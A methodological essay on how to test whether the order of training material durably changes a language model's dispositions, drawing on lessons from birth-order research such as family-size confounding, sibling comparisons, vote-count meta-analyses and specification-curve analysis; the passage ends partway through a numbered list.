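# Designing Studies of Whether Training Order Durably Shapes a Model's Dispositions

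## What it means for training order to shape a disposition

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters in response to training material, in stages that use different material and methods. Training order is the sequence in which they apply a fixed set of material or methods. Suppose one model trains first on texts about honesty and then on mathematics, while an identical copy trains on the mathematics first. Do the two models end up differing in honesty, and does any difference survive further training? The answer matters for deciding when to train on material meant to make a model safe. Changing that material later means repeating most of the training run if it came near the start, but only a small part if it came near the end.

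### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions, and then a shorter stage teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, while the formula limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of itself. In reinforcement learning, the model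 writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the correct one scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

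A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Researchers can start several runs from the same checkpoint; each run is a branch, and the branches together form a lineage. Every run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as how the software shuffles the examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds still come out slightly different, so researchers must judge any claim about order against that chance variation. Because the seed usually sets the shuffling, this variation already includes the effects of small differences in the order of examples. The open question is how the order of whole bodies of material affects the model.

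"Curriculum" once meant a gradual increase in the difficulty or diversity of training data, but Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term now covers any strategic ordering of the data. By that standard, midtraining is a coarse curriculum. Liu and colleagues also measure catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning under later training, as the rise in a model's prediction error on general text after it has trained on something narrower. Forgetting is one reason order could matter. Each stage of training starts from the parameters the previous stage left, and its effect depends on them. If each batch of material simply added a fixed amount to the parameters, the result would be the same in any order.

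### Dispositions, capabilities, facts and single answers

The word "disposition" comes from philosophy, where the standard example is a fragile glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus conditions (striking the glass) and its manifestation (the glass shatters). A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, so a disposition concerns what would happen as well as what has happened. In a language model, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, for example, to refuse harmful requests or to put honesty above helpfulness.

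AI researchers often say "propensity" for much the same thing. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast with capability simply: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. The difference also shows up in the mathematics. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model a propensity with two such curves multiplied together:

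P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. For example, a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

A researcher can learn little about the strength of a preference from a single choice. In their example, a system with a taste for red objects must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but with $200 in the blue pot, only a strong preference does. Seeing one choice therefore lets the researcher judge only roughly whether the preference is above or below one threshold. Estimating its strength takes many items with different amounts at stake.

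Capability can confound this measurement. A model that cannot write a computer virus and a model that declines to write one may produce equally harmless output. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models use dangerous tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so neither is a reliable proxy for the other. A training order that makes a model better at understanding questions may change its score on an ethics test without changing what it tends to do.

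A disposition also differs from a memorised fact, since a model can recite that a good assistant admits its errors and still not admit them. A lasting trace of training order is not always a disposition either. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations still carried a signal of which material came earlier, even after long further training on all of the material mixed together, but such a signal need not affect behaviour. A disposition also covers more than a single answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) treats a model's ability to predict its reply to one prompt as separable from any grasp of how it behaves across situations. Behaviour can also depend heavily on the prompt. *EigenBench* (2025), which looked for tendencies that persist across prompts, attributed 21% of the variation in its scores to the underlying model and 79% to the persona the prompt asked for.

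A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow. Some philosophers hold that the glass is still disposed to break and that the packing masks the disposition. Others reply that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. An experimenter does not need to settle this dispute, but does need to write down the conditions under which a model is expected to show a disposition. For example, "refuses requests for weapon-making instructions, in English, with no standing instructions from the operator" is specific enough to test, while "refuses harmful requests" is too loose. A second test can then change one of the conditions.

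### The order effect

Take two bodies of material, A and B, and one starting checkpoint. One set of branches trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then train on the same further material, C, for t tokens. With Y as the score on a test of the disposition, the order effect is

D(t) = mean Y after (A, B, C) − mean Y after (B, A, C)

where the means run over test prompts and over seeds. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, write down a swap of this kind, with filtered web text and safety text as the two materials and 500 million tokens of each.

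D(0) alone is hard to interpret. At that point one branch has just finished B and the other has just finished A, so any difference between them may reflect only recency, meaning how little training separates the material from the test. Training both branches further on C makes A and B less recent. To call an effect durable, a researcher therefore has to specify in advance how much further training to do before measuring again and what size the effect must still exceed.

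An invented example shows how the cases differ. Let A be text in which assistants admit mistakes, B mathematics, and C ordinary instruction data. Y is the percentage of test conversations in which the model admits an error. Each cell gives the effect of order, which is Y for A-then-B minus Y for B-then-A. The effect counts as durable if it is still at least 5 percentage points after training on 1 billion tokens of C.

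| Order effect | t = 0 | t = 100 million | t = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 58 − 74 = −16 | 61 − 68 = −7 | 64 − 65 = −1 |
| Durable | 58 − 74 = −16 | 60 − 71 = −11 | 62 − 71 = −9 |
| Latent | 66 − 67 = −1 | 63 − 67 = −4 | 54 − 66 = −12 |

The temporary and durable effects look identical at t = 0, so only the later tests can distinguish them. The latent effect doesn't show at t = 0, and a researcher who stopped testing there would report that order made no difference. It emerges later because the same further training changes the two branches by different amounts. Lu and colleagues call this kind of hidden difference an imprint, though they mainly compare branches with different final material rather than branches given the same material in different orders.

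Before a latent effect appears, one branch may already have a weaker tendency to admit errors, but something masks the weakness, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Or the two tendencies may be equal at that point and differ only in their resistance to further training. D(t) cannot distinguish these two cases, but a test at t = 0 under changed conditions might.

Durability also depends on C. If C contains many examples of assistants admitting errors, both branches may rise to nearly 100%, and the difference between them will vanish because neither can go much higher. The sign of D(t) matters too, because an effect that goes from −10 to +10 is equally large at both ends, even though the order that looked better at first has become the worse one.

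### Three expectations

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, expect early material to influence a model most. They reason that a model acquires most of its patterns of thought in pretraining, along with whatever values the text happens to carry, so by post-training the window for deep alignment "may already have closed". Developers now build a model's abilities first and address its values afterwards, which in their view produces shallow alignment that users can easily bypass. They propose "model raising", which would include values from the first token by rewriting the pretraining text as the experience of a single first-person narrator who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and reflects on what happens. The text would run from simple to complex, with plain definitions of honesty early on, historical cases of corruption in the middle,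 and hard dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law towards the end.

This manifesto reports no experiment, and the training it proposes would change several things at once. A corpus that includes values throughout, from the start, probably contains more value-related text than an ordinary one, and its wording differs too. A "raised" model might well behave better for those reasons, even if training order had no effect.

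Others share the expectation in weaker forms. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, write that tendencies acquired early "may be difficult to overwrite", and cite work on "alignment elasticity", a model's reported tendency to revert towards its pretraining behaviour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) calls pretraining's influence on values "difficult to override", and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites a growing body of work on the benefits of early exposure. But part of the case rests on the size of pretraining, which is an argument about dose, the amount of material. Trillions of tokens might outweigh a few billion wherever they came in training.

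Researchers more often assume that the latest material dominates than argue for it. According to Tice and colleagues, much post-training research assumes that pretraining leaves a fairly neutral base for later stages to shape. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the corresponding worry that values learned in midtraining would "wash out". Lu and colleagues come closest to defending the importance of late material, but they claim only that the last material before post-training affects how a model responds to post-training. This claim doesn't fully support either view, because it combines recency within pretraining with persistence after it.

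A third possibility is that the effects of training order do not last. The essay *path dependence in ml inductive biases*, published on the forum LessWrong, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, features learned early can remove the need for alternatives, and early interventions last. When it is low, later training replaces clumsy early structures with better ones, and many training paths lead to the same result. The essay is mostly agnostic about which case holds, but one commenter would bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, and another offered to take the other side.

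*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) provides some support for the view that the effects of training order fade. Models trained on the same text sorted in different ways went through the same phases of learning, and differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. But the study measured stability and accuracy, and training order could affect dispositions differently.

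Suppose again that A promotes the behaviour and B has no bearing on it. If early material has the deepest effect, D(t) should be positive and stay positive. If the latest material dominates, D(0) should be negative, because the B-then-A branch saw A last. C then becomes the latest material for both branches, so D(t) should shrink towards zero. The recency view, taken strictly, therefore predicts a temporary effect, and its prediction after long further training matches that of the view that order washes out. Neither view predicts a latent effect. The answer may also differ between models. Robert Kirk, another commenter on the LessWrong essay, thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not.

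### What siblings can and cannot teach

Psychologists have spent about a century on a similar question, whether firstborn and later-born children develop different personalities because of their birth order. Many early studies compared people from different families, which confounded birth order with family size. Researchers made progress by comparing siblings. In studies of training order, comparing two finished models from different companies is like a between-family comparison, because the models may have been trained on safety text at different points but also differ in nearly everything else. Two branches of one checkpoint are like siblings, so comparing them is like a within-family comparison.

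The comparison with siblings is imperfect, and several of the differences make models easier to study. Branches start as exact copies, while siblings start with different genes. A researcher can randomly assign the order of training, which is impossible with the order of birth. Siblings also compete, imitate and teach one another, so an apparent effect of birth order may really be an effect of living with an older sibling. Branches have no contact unless somebody feeds the output of one to another, so explanations based on sibling rivalry don't apply to them. Models are also easier to test, because a researcher can ask a saved copy thousands of questions without changing it.

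Birth order also differs from training order in that it is a child's position among other people, while training order is the sequence of experiences within one model's history. A closer human parallel would be two children who had the same lessons in a different order, which birth-order research does not study. Its methods are useful here, but its findings about personality are not evidence about models. Aydin and colleagues compare training to raising a child, but they caution against relying too heavily on such intuitions.

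Training many models also takes a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues put one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. A survey of siblings can include thousands of families, but a study that varies pretraining may have only a handful of runs. Asking each model thousands of test questions does not make up for having too few runs, because all of its answers come from the same run.

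## Birth-order studies that compared people from different families

Most early birth-order researchers recorded whether each person in a sample was a firstborn, middle or youngest child, then compared the groups' averages. This design needs only one member of each family, which keeps costs low and makes very large samples possible. Its weakness is that the firstborn and later-born groups come from different mixes of families.

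### Galton's scientists and Adler's theory

In *English Men of Science* (1874), Francis Galton counted 22 only sons, 26 eldest sons and 15 youngest sons among 99 eminent scientists. The other 36 were middle children, split about evenly between the elder and younger halves of their families. Galton concluded that elder sons had "decided advantages of nurture". He thought that they were more likely to have independent means, and that their parents treated them more as companions and gave them responsibility sooner.

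Only sons and eldest sons together make up 48 of the 99, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large comparable families were. If every family had exactly two sons, for example, half of all sons would be eldest sons. Galton's comparison of eldest with youngest sons is sounder, because every family with at least two sons has one of each. Without any effect of birth order, the two groups should be about the same size, however large the families. Galton counted 26 eldest and 15 youngest sons, but if each of those 41 men had been equally likely to be either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

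The Austrian psychiatrist Alfred Adler proposed a theory of birth order in the early twentieth century. According to *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?*, a study of Swedish population records, Adler held that firstborns conform more to their parents once a sibling arrives. The siblings then settle into different roles, which reduces their rivalry for the parents' attention. Adler also expected middle children to feel ignored and youngest children to be spoiled. His theory concerns how siblings in the same family come to differ, but much of the research that followed compared people from different families.

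### How family size can look like birth order

In a hypothetical sample of 100 two-child families and 100 four-child families, every child from a two-child family scores 50 on a personality test, and every child from a four-child family scores 54. Siblings have identical scores, so birth order has no effect.

| Position | Children from two-child families (score 50) | Children from four-child families (score 54) | Mean score |
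|---|---|---|---|
| Firstborn | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Middle | 0 | 200 | 54 |
| Youngest | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| All later-borns | 100 | 300 | 53 |

The firstborns average (100 × 50 + 100 × 54) / 200 = 52, and the later-borns average (100 × 50 + 300 × 54) / 400 = 53. A researcher who did not ask about family size would report that later-borns score higher than firstborns and that middle children score highest. These differences arise because firstborns make up half the children in the two-child families but only a quarter in the four-child families, and middle children come only from the larger families.

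Youngest children average 52, the same as firstborns, because each family has one of each. Galton's comparison of eldest and youngest sons is fairly safe for the same reason. Comparing firstborns with everyone else is riskier, as is any comparison that involves middle children. Including only children can distort the comparison further. If a careless study added 100 of them, all scoring 48, and counted them as firstborns, the firstborn average would drop to 50.7 and the gap between firstborns and later-borns would grow from 1 point to 2.3.

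The same illusion can make firstborns appear to score higher. People from larger families usually score lower on intelligence tests, and swapping the 50 and the 54 in the example to reflect this puts firstborns ahead by 52 to 51. A larger sample does not help. With 100,000 families of each size, every mean in the table would be the same, and a significance test would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

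Family size is also related to many other factors, including wealth. The psychologist Rodica Damian, quoted by the University of Illinois, said that richer families tend to have fewer children, so a higher proportion of their children are firstborns, who also have access to more resources. Researchers could then mistake an effect of wealth for an effect of being born first.

### Correcting for family size

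The simplest remedy is to compare people only with others from families of the same size, which statisticians call stratifying. In the invented example, this removes every difference. In 1973, Lillian Belmont and Francis Marolla did this with the reasoning-test scores of nearly 400,000 Dutch men whom the army had examined at about 19. Scores fell as family size rose, but firstborns also outscored later-borns from families of the same size, so family size alone could not have caused the birth-order difference.

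Stratifying by family size had a different result in a much smaller sample. In *Family Characteristics and Achievement*, Olneck and Bills looked at the test scores of 1,216 men who had been sixth-graders in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Average scores tended to fall at later birth positions, but when Olneck and Bills also separated the men by family size, they found no interpretable pattern. They called family size the most serious variable a birth-order study could omit. Their result doesn't refute the Dutch one, because dividing 1,216 men among so many combinations of family size and birth position leaves few in each, and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

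Regression avoids splitting the sample into so many small groups. In its plainest form, the researcher fits

score = a + b × (birth order) + c × (family size) + error

and reads b as the difference that each later position makes among people from families of the same size. The formula assumes that a second child and a sixth child change a family by the same amount. Olneck and Bills found instead that the effect of an additional sibling shrank as families grew. When a straight line fits family size badly, part of the error can end up in b, where it looks like an effect of order. Birth order and family size are also strongly correlated, since a fifth child can only come from a family of at least five, and this makes it hard to estimate b and c separately.

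The economists Alison Booth and Hiau Joo Kee proposed an index to reduce that correlation. Sheppard and Monden (2020), in *When does family size matter?*, describe how it works. The average birth order in a family of a given size is (size + 1) / 2, and the index compares a child's position with that average:

index = birth order / ((family size + 1) / 2)

The firstborn in a two-child family has an index of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and the second child has 1.33. In a four-child family the values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The mean is 1 for families of any size. Among the 600 children in the invented example, family size has a correlation of 0.44 with birth order and zero with the index. Sheppard and Monden report that in census data from England and Wales, using the index instead of birth order cut the correlation with family size from 0.68 to 0.09. They then used the index to study the school exam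 grades of 14,257 English teenagers. Pupils from larger families had lower grades, but birth order was only weakly related to grades and was statistically significant in only some of their models.

The index still depends on family size, despite a correlation near zero, because its lowest and highest values come from the largest families. It also gives an only child a value of 1, the same as the middle child of three, so an analysis that used the index alone could not detect a difference between them. In the largest recent survey, only children and middle children were the two groups furthest apart.

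None of these methods deals with differences between families of the same size. Comparing the average firstborn and fourth-born from four-child families would be fair if a survey reached every child in those families, because both groups would come from the same households, but few surveys come close to that. The men in Belmont and Marolla's sample were all born between 1944 and 1947, so it could include brothers close in age but almost never both the firstborn and the fourth-born of one family. A firstborn from a four-child family had parents who started their family in the mid-1940s, while a fourth-born's parents had started years earlier. The two sets of parents may have differed in age, schooling and income, and in how usual it was for people like them to have four children. A researcher can control for these differences in the regression, but only for those they have thought of and measured.

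Parents can also decide whether to have another child based on the children they already have. If some couples stop after a difficult baby, youngest children will be more difficult on average, even though being born last did not make them difficult. Comparing only families of the same final size does not remove this bias.

### From reviews to vote counts

By the early 1970s, there were enough studies for reviewers to see that the findings conflicted badly. Carmi Schooler titled his 1972 review *Birth Order Effects: Not Here, Not Now!* Breland (1973) replied in *Birth Order Effects*, which dealt with verbal ability. Before analysing their own data, Olneck and Bills read several reviews and concluded from them that the effects were weak and inconsistent. They also objected to inventing an explanation afterwards for each result that did not fit. Theories like Adler's make that easy, because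 a firstborn who loses the parents' undivided attention could plausibly become either more obedient or more resentful.

The Swiss researchers Cécile Ernst and Jules Angst published a much larger review in 1983, covering hundreds of studies from around the world. Judith Rich Harris reports in *The Mystery of Born to Rebel* (2002) that they gave most weight to studies that controlled for family size and social class. They concluded that birth order and family size "do not have a strong impact on personality". Because so many of the studies were poor, they also ran their own, which measured twelve aspects of personality in 7,582 young adults in Zurich. In two-child families, firstborns and second-borns did not differ significantly on any of these. In larger families, the only significant difference was that youngest children scored slightly lower on masculinity. With twelve traits tested, one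 significant result is not much more than chance would produce.

Frank Sulloway, a historian of science, revived the subject in 1996 with his book *Born to Rebel*. He argued that siblings compete for their parents' favour by taking up different niches, and that firstborns become ambitious, conventional and domineering while later-borns become rebellious and open to new ideas. Much of his evidence concerned historical figures, but he also re-examined the studies in Ernst and Angst's review and reached the opposite conclusion from theirs. In the studies that had controlled for social class or family size, he counted 72 results in favour of his theory, 14 against it and 110 that showed no difference. He wrote that the odds of this happening by chance were "less than 1 in a billion billion".

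Sulloway called this a meta-analysis, but it was a vote count, a tally of which results were significant and in which direction. A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes and gives more weight to larger studies. If birth order had no effect and every result were independent, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 5 false positives in the predicted direction among 196 results, which is why 72 looked so impressive. That calculation fails because the results were not independent. One study could supply several of the 196 findings. Harris made her own tally from Ernst and Angst's pages and found that a single sample of 384 young children had supplied eleven findings and a sample of 981 students another ten.

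The sociologist John Modell, reviewing the book in *Science*, reported that he could not reproduce the count or even come near it. Harris could not reproduce it either. She tallied 179 findings from 116 studies, with 52 for the theory, 13 against, 109 showing no difference and 5 unclear. Her totals for unfavourable and null results were almost the same as Sulloway's, so nearly all of the disagreement was over 20 favourable findings. Sulloway said he had gone back to the original reports and corrected more than forty errors by Ernst and Angst. By Harris's count, 37 of the corrections worked in his favour. Frederic Townsend, a third critic, checked the originals and concluded that most of the errors were Sulloway's own. According to Harris, Sulloway had not released a list of the 196 findings as of 2002, and the dispute could not be settled without it.

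Sulloway also tested whether unpublished null results could overturn his conclusion. He used a test devised by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, which estimates that overturning a finding based on s significant and n non-significant studies would take about 19s − n unpublished null results. The finding passes if that number exceeds 5(s + n) + 10. Sulloway's figures pass, with 1,244 against a threshold of 990, while Harris's tally narrowly fails, with 861 against 905. Neither result is strong evidence, because Rosenthal's formulas require independent studies. Stronger evidence of publication bias is that 40% of the findings from small studies in Harris's tally supported the theory, compared with 19% of those from large ones.

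Harris was not neutral, because she had a rival theory that birth order affects how people behave around their parents and siblings but not elsewhere. Her tally also relied on Ernst and Angst's summaries, so it can't show whether those summaries were right. But her complaint about independence holds regardless of whose count was correct, and so does a problem with Sulloway's rule for including studies. He accepted studies that had controlled for social class *or* family size. A study that controlled only for class could still contain the illusion in the worked example, and it would count as support for his theory.

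Sulloway replied that the large null studies were flawed too. They relied on self-reports, whereas parents rating their children, or siblings comparing themselves with one another, generally do report birth-order differences. He also argued, correctly, that comparing people from different families can produce spurious results, but that objection applies equally to every between-family study in his own count.

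### Ashton and Lee's survey

The most prominent recent study of this kind is Ashton and Lee's *Personality differences between birth order categories and across sibship sizes* (2025). The two psychologists had earlier developed the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six broad traits. One of these, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, and is missing from the five-trait model that most earlier studies used. HEXACO's version of Agreeableness is mostly about patience and forgiveness.

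Ashton and Lee drew their samples from people who took the questionnaire on a public website open to anyone. Live Science's *Middle children are more agreeable, humble and honest than siblings* reports that 710,797 adults said whether they were an only, oldest, middle or youngest child, and another 74,920 also said how many children were in the family. According to Dolan's *Are middle children more cooperative and honest?* (2025), participants had to answer all 100 items and pass three attention checks, and in the smaller sample their birth order had to be consistent with their family size. Ashton and Lee adjusted all the comparisons for age and sex.

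In the large sample, middle children averaged highest on Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness, followed by youngest, oldest and only children. According to Brock University's *Middle children more co-operative than siblings, says Brock co-led research*, Ashton and Lee at first wondered whether there was "something special" about being in the middle. They then realised that family size might be responsible and added the question about it to their survey. The table gives the differences as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

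| Groups compared | Honesty-Humility | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Middle children above only children | at least 0.20 | at least 0.20 |
| People from families of six or more above only children | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Middle or youngest above oldest, same family size | up to 0.10 | up to 0.10 |

These differences are small. For the largest, Ashton and Lee calculated that a randomly chosen person from a family of six or more will be more agreeable than a randomly chosen only child about 60% of the time. The same calculation for a d of 0.10 gives 53%, barely better than chance. Openness to Experience, a trait that includes intellectual curiosity, showed the opposite pattern. Only children scored about 0.10 higher than everyone else, and oldest children scored about 0.10 higher than middle and youngest children from families of the same size.

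Ashton and Lee told Dolan that the birth-order differences in the two cooperative traits were "mainly a reflection" of family size, but they did not give a percentage. The 0.20 and 0.10 figures compare different groups, so subtracting one from the other does not show that family size explains half the difference. The 0.20 is the gap between middle children and only children, who never come from families of the same size, so no analysis can determine how much of that gap is due to birth order and how much to family size.

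The ranking of youngest above oldest may be more informative. In the worked example, these two groups have identical averages because every family with at least two children has one of each. If Ashton and Lee's volunteers came evenly from all positions in such families, family size alone could not put youngest children ahead. Youngest children also score slightly higher than oldest children among people from families of the same size. This could be a real effect of order, but the comparison has the same weakness as the Dutch one. An oldest and a youngest child who are both 40 now have parents from different generations, and adjusting for the participants' own age does not correct for this.

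Religion could explain some of the link with family size, since religious parents tend to have more children. When Ashton and Lee adjusted for how religiously people were raised and how religious they were now, the differences between family sizes shrank by about a quarter. A d of 0.36, for instance, would fall to about 0.27. The remaining three-quarters includes the effect of everything the survey did not measure, so Live Science's conclusion that birth order and family size were responsible for it does not follow. The adjustment could also be too strong in one respect. Cooperative people may be more likely to stay religious, and adjusting for current religiousness would then remove some of the personality difference itself.

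In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study finds that being born into a large family is associated with…*, Ruben Arslan, a researcher at the University of Leipzig, accepted the results on birth order, which he thought confirmed that it accounts for only very small differences in personality. He questioned the link between family size and personality because Ashton and Lee had adjusted for religion but not for country, first language, social class or the personalities of parents who choose to have many children. The link might reflect a region where people were more cooperative and also had more children.

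Arslan's example works in the same way as the confusion of birth order with family size. Suppose everyone in one region scores 54 and everyone in another scores 50, whatever the size of their family. In the first region 80% of people come from large families, and in the second 20% do. If the survey draws equally from both regions, people from large families will average 53.2 and people from small ones 50.8, a gap of 2.4 points even though family size has no effect in either region. Arslan suggested that something like this could explain why earlier studies, most of them within a single country, had found smaller differences. Live Science mentions a 2019 study that compared only children with people who had siblings, also on HEXACO traits, and found vanishingly small differences.

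Ashton, speaking to Brock University, favoured a simpler explanation, that children with more siblings have to compromise more and may keep the habit. The survey data cannot show whether this explanation or Arslan's is correct. Ashton and Lee do not appear to have published a reply to Arslan, but they told Dolan that they planned to test the findings in non-English-speaking countries. If the link appeared within each of many countries, national differences could no longer explain it, but the parents' personalities and social class still could. Comparing siblings would hold much of this background constant, but this would help only with questions about birth order, because siblings who grow up together usually have the same family size.

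## Birth-order studies that compared siblings

Comparing siblings controls for most differences between families, because siblings usually share the same parents and childhood home. But it requires data on at least two children from each family, so samples tend to be smaller.

### How a sibling comparison works

The standard statistical model gives every family its own baseline. In the notation of Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, slightly simplified, it is

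Y_ij = a_i + b · X_ij + e_ij

Here Y_ij is the score of child j in family i, and X_ij is 1 for a firstborn and 0 for a later-born. The coefficient b is the effect of being firstborn, and e_ij covers everything else particular to that child, including luck on the day of the test. The baseline a_i, which statisticians call a fixed effect, absorbs whatever the siblings share, such as their parents' schooling, religion, region and family size, even if the researcher has not measured or thought of it.

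In an invented example, two siblings come from a family with a baseline of 54, and being firstborn adds 1 point. The firstborn has a good day (e = +3) and the second-born a bad one (e = −2), so they score 54 + 1 + 3 = 58 and 54 + 0 − 2 = 52. The difference is 6, which is the 1-point effect plus 5 points of luck. The baseline cancels out, whatever its value. Over thousands of pairs, the luck averages out and b remains. In the earlier example of two-child and four-child families, where all siblings had identical scores, every pair would have a difference of zero and the false advantage of later-borns would disappear.

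If a survey reached every child in every family, an ordinary regression on birth order and family size would give the same answer as comparing siblings, because a complete family's average birth order depends only on its size. The two methods give different answers because most surveys reach only one child per family.

Sjölander and colleagues point out that a family's weight in the result depends on how much X varies among its children. With birth order coded as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the squared distances from the family's average add up to 0.5 in a two-child family and 5 in a four-child family, so the larger family has ten times the weight. If each later position lowered scores by 1 point in four-child families and had no effect in two-child families, a sample with equal numbers of both would give an estimate of −0.91 per position, although the average across families is −0.5. Coding birth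 order as firstborn or later-born makes the weights much more even, at 0.5 and 0.75.

The model also makes two assumptions that are hard to satisfy when studying birth order: that no factor differing between siblings is related to both birth order and the score, and that one sibling's position or outcome doesn't affect the other's.

### Siblings who rated one another

One of the first large sibling comparisons after Sulloway's *Born to Rebel* supported his theory. *Birth Order Effects on Personality and Achievement Within Families* (Paulhus, Trapnell and Chen, 1999) reported four studies in which people from 1,022 families compared themselves with their siblings. In the first, 164 students in California named the scholastic achiever and the rebel in their family. In two-child families, 65% named the firstborn as the achiever and 61% named the second-born as the rebel, where chance would give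 50%. In a second study, of 395 Canadian students, the figures were 63% and 64%.

The third and fourth studies added more traits. People tended to rank firstborns as the most conscientious and later-borns as the most liberal and agreeable, while extraversion showed no pattern. The differences were fairly large by the standards of this field. The students reported that the later-born was the rebel in 61% and 64% of pairs, whereas a difference of 0.10 standard deviations would produce only about 53%.

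The obvious weakness is that participants knew who was older and may have had ideas about what older siblings are like. Paulhus and colleagues tested for this in the second study. They asked 217 of the students to write down the birth order of the children in their family before choosing the achiever and the rebel. The other 178 wrote only the initials of the achiever and the rebel, and were not asked about birth order until afterwards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. But this test removed only the reminder of birth order, which the students already knew.

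Paulhus and colleagues replied that stereotypes about birth order probably exist because they are true, since siblings would otherwise have to ignore a lifetime of evidence about one another. This argument is strongest for achievement, because most people know which sibling got better grades, and weaker for traits like agreeableness. Siblings mostly see each other at home, where the elder may have been in charge for years, and someone who is domineering towards a younger sister can be mild at work.

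Age could also explain the results, because the younger siblings of 20-year-old students are often teenagers, and teenagers rebel. The fourth study therefore used 260 questionnaires from adults over 40 whose siblings were all at least 30, and found much the same pattern. This makes teenage rebellion an unlikely explanation but does not address the problem of what the raters knew.

### Large surveys of self-reported personality

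A researcher can avoid that problem by having each sibling describe themselves without comparing themselves with anyone. Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *Examining the Effects of Birth Order on Personality*, did this with national surveys from the United States (5,240 people), Great Britain (4,489) and Germany (10,457). They compared siblings within families and, separately, unrelated people from different families.

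Neither method showed an effect on extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness or imagination. Intelligence test scores did decline slightly from firstborns to later-borns. Self-reported intellect, which covers how quick and eager to learn people consider themselves, also declined by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The decline in self-reported intellect persisted after the researchers controlled for measured intelligence, so later-borns' lower test scores cannot fully explain it.

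Damian and the psychologist Brent Roberts published a far larger study that year, with 377,000 American high school students. They compared people from different families but, according to PsyPost's *Birth order has little to no effect on personality and intelligence* (2024), controlled for age, sex, family size, family structure and the parents' socioeconomic status. Firstborns were slightly more conscientious, more dominant and less agreeable, the directions Sulloway predicted, but the average correlation between birth order and personality was only 0.02.

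With 377,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 is more than 12 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But if half the students were firstborns, the two groups would differ by only about 0.04 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen firstborn would outscore a randomly chosen later-born about 51% of the time. Neuroscience News' *Intelligence and Personality Not Influenced by Birth Order* reports that Damian and Roberts concluded the differences have no practical relevance to people's lives. It is also doubtful that birth order causes these differences, because a small leftover difference between the families of firstborns and later-borns could easily produce a correlation of 0.02.

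The two 2015 studies have opposite weaknesses, since one didn't compare siblings and the other had far fewer people. Both found that any effect of birth order on broad personality traits is close to zero, and their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

### Specification-curve analysis

Studying only broad traits might miss effects on narrower ones, such as willingness to take risks. Many earlier studies had reported birth-order effects on narrow traits, but many of their findings were contradictory. For example, studies of locus of control, or how far people feel in charge of their own lives, had found that firstborns felt more in charge, less in charge or no different. One reason is that researchers can analyse the same data in many defensible ways and report whichever gives a significant result.

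Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle (2017), in *Probing birth-order effects on narrow traits using specification-curve analysis*, dealt with this by running all the defensible analyses together. They again used the German survey to examine ten narrow traits, plus a single question about intellect to check that the method could find a known effect. The procedure has four steps.

1. List every choice that earlier studies had made. Rohrer and colleagues could compare people within or between families (2 options), adjust scores for age or not (2), count all children who grew up together or only full siblings (2), and record exact position or just firstborn against later-born (2). They also had three rules about age gaps between siblings, three ways of treating gender and five selections of family size.
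2. Run every combination. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 720 analyses for each trait, and two or three times as many where the trait itself could be scored in more than one way.
3. Sort the estimates by size and plot them, which gives the specification curve, and count how many are significant at the 5% level.
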